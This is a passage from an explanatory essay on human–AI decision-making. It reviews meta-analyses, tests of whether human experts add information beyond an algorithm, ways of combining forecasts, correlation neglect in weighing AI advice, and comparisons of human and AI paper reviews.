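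The gap remains with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the only 171 comparisons that also had a result for AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18).

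The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so the results provide little evidence about the latest models. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of similar evidence, concludes that where AI already makes better decisions than people, people have repeatedly made the results worse unless someone designed the collaboration deliberately.

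Dividing the work between people and AI is a promising design. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better against both standards when people and AI handled different parts of a task. These experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

People might also do better with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in a single session and never told them the right answers. Only 10 papers included a condition in which people were told. When the AI explained its suggestions, the average g was +0.30 if people were also told the right answers and −0.31 if they weren't.

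The positive figure comes from 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study had varied only whether people learned the answers. Still, an explanation is plausibly more useful to someone who can find out when the AI was wrong.

### Testing whether people know something extra

A person in a team that does badly may still know something that the software doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that can detect extra information even in people who are less accurate than the software:

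1. Find pairs of cases with identical inputs to the software.
2. Within each pair, swap the expert's two decisions or leave them alone, at random, and count the errors.
3. Repeat this many times. If the expert's real decisions have fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, the expert must know something that the inputs don't contain.

The researchers applied this to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, such as blood pressure and pulse. Doctors decided whom to admit to hospital, and an admission counted as right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days or had to return after being sent home. The doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. It would have caught 98% of the patients who needed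 admission, while the doctors caught 99%.

The doctors nevertheless knew something that the score did not include. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, swapping the doctors' decisions would have changed the number of errors in 44 pairs. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of those, compared with about 22 expected by chance. They may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which make bleeding worse but are not part of the score.

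This doesn't show that the doctors should overrule the score, or how much their information is worth. It also applies only to those nine facts, and software that read the doctors' notes might have as much information as they did. The decision can also affect the outcome, since admitted patients are more likely to receive urgent treatment, which could make admitting them look wise. The researchers reduced this problem by counting patients who returned, and in these hospitals a different specialist usually decided on the treatment. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose job is to affect what happens to students.

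No two X-rays are identical, so images need a different approach. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) groups cases so that no model of a chosen type can predict which ones within a group are positive, and then checks whether a person can.

Suppose half the patients in such a group have a condition. The models can do no better than a probability of 0.5 for each patient, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If a radiologist is right about 70% of these patients, a formula can use 0.7 when the radiologist reports the condition and 0.3 when they don't. The error falls to

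0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

On chest X-rays, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms on average, but their judgement improved the predictions for a subset of nearly 30% of patients. The method identifies these patients in advance, so a hospital could ask for a radiologist's opinion only on them. However, the radiologists may be using something visible on the X-ray that a better model could learn to detect. Better predictions also help only if they change decisions, as Shah and colleagues showed with boundary regret.

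### Measuring what the extra information is worth

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure extra information by its effect on decisions. Let D be the decisions already on record, V some further information, and R the best average payoff that anyone could achieve from a given set of information. The added value of V is then

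R(D and V) − R(D).

If D is the AI score and V is the person's judgement, the measure is the value of review averaged over all cases. We can also use the measure in the other direction, to find how much of the AI's information people fail to use.

Suppose an AI system is confident about half its cases, where it is right 95% of the time, and unsure about the rest, where it is right 65% of the time. Overall, it is right 80% of the time. Reviewers who see its answers are right 75% of the time in both halves. The best way to combine their answers is to follow the AI when it is confident and the reviewers when it isn't, which would be right 85% of the time.

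- The reviewers' decisions could add 5 points to the AI's 80%.
- The AI's answers could add 10 points to the reviewers' 75%, although the reviewers have already seen them.

The reviewers can therefore contribute something, but they waste much of the AI's advice. An organisation that knew only the 75% and 80% figures might conclude that the reviewers were useless.

The earlier paper *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to people judging whether videos were fake. People working alone made the least use of flickering faces, the clue the AI used best. Even after seeing the AI's predictions, people used this clue much less effectively than the AI did. A prediction doesn't tell people what to look at, so Guo and colleagues suggest better explanations might help.

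The measure gives an upper limit, because it assumes that someone knows exactly how the answers and the truth are related and always acts on that knowledge. It shows that the reviewers in the example could reach 85%, but not how they could do so. It also requires past cases with known outcomes and a payoff for each kind of decision. In an online experiment, Guo and colleagues found that people improved more with an AI system that had more to add to their own judgements, so the limit is still a useful guide to choosing a system.

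### Why good forecasts can combine badly

Averaging a person's and an AI system's probabilities can be unsafe even when both are calibrated, as in the following 64 cases.

| Cases | Right answer | Person's probability of yes | AI probability of yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 27 | yes | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 3 | no | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
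| 27 | yes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 |

The person is calibrated. They give a probability of 0.9 in 30 cases, and the answer is yes in 27 of them. They give 0.4 in 5 cases, and the answer is yes in 2. Whenever they are certain, they are right. The same is true of the AI system.

Now suppose a probability above 0.5 counts as a yes. The person makes 5 mistakes, 3 where they say 0.9 and the answer is no, and 2 where they say 0.4 and the answer is yes. The AI also makes 5. The average of their probabilities is above 0.5 in every case, so averaging is wrong in all 6 cases where the answer is no, one more mistake than either forecaster makes alone.

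Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that any fixed rule for combining forecasters' calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no answers will make more mistakes than the worst forecaster on some set of cases, unless the rule essentially always follows the same forecaster. The result applies to majority voting and to following whoever is more confident.

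This is because calibration describes each forecaster separately. The person's forecasts of 0.9 are right 90% of the time overall, but never when the AI gives 0.4. Further information can change the answer unless a calibrated forecaster is certain. An organisation can therefore safely follow the person except when the AI is certain. In the example, this reduces mistakes from 5 to 3.

A method for combining the forecasts could do better still if it had a record of both forecasts and the truth in past cases. It would learn that 0.9 and 0.4 together always mean no, and would make no mistakes. Another solution is to use forecasters whose errors are independent, but nobody can guarantee that for a person and an AI system.

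The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also applies only when the aim is to get as many yes-or-no answers right as possible. If the aim is to minimise squared error, the average of two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate one.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When a person combines AI advice with their own opinion, the result depends on what the advice adds and how well they use it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* expresses this as an equation:

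benefit of AI advice = value of its added information − loss from misusing it.

The value of the added information is how much an ideal decision-maker who already knew everything the person knows would gain from it. The loss from misuse is how far the person falls short of that ideal. The equation holds exactly for squared error and some other common measures of error.

Added information can be valuable even if the AI is useless on its own. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 1,000 people, and doctors treat it only if it is more likely than not. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, and their mistakes are independent. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%, so the doctor doesn't treat the patient. After flags from both, the probability is 83%, which is high enough to treat.

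Advice adds much less if it rests on evidence the person already has. The paper defines information overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already knows. Suppose an appraiser estimates a house's value from equally informative clues with independent errors. The appraiser knows 40 clues and has general knowledge of local prices worth another 10. The average squared error of a good estimate is inversely proportional to the number of clues behind it, so if we scale the appraiser's error to 100, the error with any number of clues is 5,000 divided by that number.

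An AI system has the same general knowledge and 20 clues, but the appraiser already knows 15 of them, so the overlap is 75%. An ideal appraiser would add the 5 new clues and reduce the error to 5,000/55, or about 91. A real one may treat the AI's estimate as entirely new evidence, a mistake called correlation neglect. This appraiser thinks there are 70 clues when there are only 55, and gives the 15 shared ones double weight. If T is the number of clues the appraiser counts and s is the number counted twice, the error is

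5,000 × (1/T + 2s/T²) = 5,000 × (1/70 + 30/4,900) ≈ 102.

The appraiser gains 9.1 from the new information and loses 11.1 from double-counting, so the advice makes the appraiser slightly worse. The radiologists who treated an AI score as separate evidence made this kind of mistake, because the score came from the same X-ray they were reading.

The table shows how the result changes with the overlap and the strength of the AI. The appraiser's error without AI is always 100.

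| Overlap | AI's clues | Shared clues | Error of AI alone | Error of appraiser with AI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | 5 | 167 | 82 | appraiser with AI |
| 25% | 120 | 30 | 38 | 40 | AI alone |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | 167 | 102 | appraiser alone |
| 75% | 40 | 30 | 100 | 93 | appraiser with AI |
| 75% | 48 | 36 | 86 | 89 | AI alone |
| 95% | 20 | 19 | 167 | 110 | appraiser alone |
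| 95% | 41 | 39 | 98 | 102 | AI alone |

With an overlap below 50%, even a weak AI helps the appraiser, because most of what it offers is new. Between 50% and 90%, a weak AI does harm, a stronger one helps, and a still stronger one does better alone. At 75%, for example, combining the two is best only if the AI has between about 25 and 46 clues. Above 90%, combining them is never best, so the organisation should use whichever is better alone. The 50% limit is general, but the 90% limit depends on how much the appraiser knows.

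### Does AI alone eventually win?

In the table, AI alone is the best choice at every overlap once it is strong enough. The paper concludes that automation is ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, but this conclusion depends on several assumptions.

The model assumes that people keep double-counting the clues they share with the AI. An appraiser who counted every clue once would always do at least as well with the AI as the AI would alone. Against an AI with 120 clues, 30 of them shared, this appraiser's error would be 36, compared with 38 for the AI. There is some evidence that people can improve. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data for three studies and found that people learned to side with the AI when it was the better performer, provided they had informative signals to learn from. But the model also treats the appraiser's time as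 free. In practice, an organisation might automate rather than pay an appraiser to reduce the error from 38 to 36.

The paper also assumes that the overlap stays the same as the AI improves. Its justification is that the AI picks up clues at random from those it can access, and so finds new and familiar ones in constant proportions. But an AI might improve mainly by finding evidence that nobody had used before. If it never shares more than half of the appraiser's 40 clues, the same formula shows that the appraiser with AI beats the AI alone, however strong the AI becomes. The appraiser still double-counts, but the clues that only they have add more accuracy than the double-counting removes.

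To do better alone than with the appraiser, the AI must also be able to find enough evidence. At an overlap of 25%, it needs about 107 clues. If it can access only 80, of which the appraiser knows 20, the AI alone will have an error of 56, compared with 50 for the appraiser and AI together.

Automation is a plausible outcome where people and AI work from the same documents or images and the AI is getting better at reading them. It is much less plausible where people regularly learn things that the AI never receives.

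### Human and AI reviews of the same papers

Reviews of scientific papers show how different human and AI judgements can be. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared comments from three AI review systems with the official human reviews of 70 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. On an average paper, people and AI both commented on about 7 paragraphs, only people commented on another 9, and only the AI systems commented on another 15.

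People and the AI systems also raised different kinds of problems. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty. The AI systems wrote a disproportionately large share of the comments on experiments, mathematics and whether the evidence supports the claims.

This suggests that people and AI could complement each other, but the researchers didn't test whether using both leads to better decisions. A program that picked 15 paragraphs at random would also find "problems" that reviewers had missed. The AI comments were better than random, since the best system found 72% of the errors that the researchers planted in other papers. But that figure doesn't measure how many of its comments are right. Users of a public version voted against 283 of its comments, and the researchers classified about 70% of those as false alarms, trivial points or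 unreasonable requests.

An editor who received all the comments would have about 31 paragraphs to consider per paper. The editor might catch a fatal flaw that the human reviewers missed, or reject a good paper because the list of complaints was so long. To find out which is more common, a conference would have to compare the decisions editors make when given human reviews, AI reviews or both, and judge those decisions by something other than the original reviewers' scores.

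### What people can add as AI improves

Better AI leaves fewer mistakes for people to correct, and human review added very little in the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The meta-analyses also suggest that a person who improves a weak AI system's decisions may make a strong system's decisions worse, as in the hotel-review task.

People make a more durable contribution when they have information the AI lacks, because the AI can't get it by reasoning better about the same inputs. The emergency doctors, for example, could talk to their patients and learn things that weren't in the risk score's data. Alur and colleagues also found that human judgement added a lot on X-rays where several models agreed, so agreement between AI systems is a poor reason to leave people out.

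But having useful information does not justify having the final say. If the doctors' advantage came from asking about blood thinners, the hospital could add that question to the form and include the answer in the score. A nurse could then collect the information, and the doctors' decisions might add nothing more. This works only for information someone has thought to ask for. A doctor who notices that a patient is confused, or has nobody at home to call for help, may be responding to something no form includes.

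People also have to decide what the AI should aim for, including how bad each kind of error is. But the screening office can decide that once, in a policy, without reviewing individual applications. Individual reviews help with these value judgments when a case raises something the policy overlooked. The experiments mostly measure accuracy or a similar score, so they would miss this benefit.

Finally, an organisation may want a person to be responsible for each decision. Guo and colleagues mention liability as a reason for people to keep final control, and Alur and colleagues warn that even if experts know nothing extra, that doesn't by itself justify automation. But an organisation also needs to record how well the AI would have done alone to tell how much accuracy it loses by keeping people in control. Most of the experiments in the 2026 analysis did not record this.
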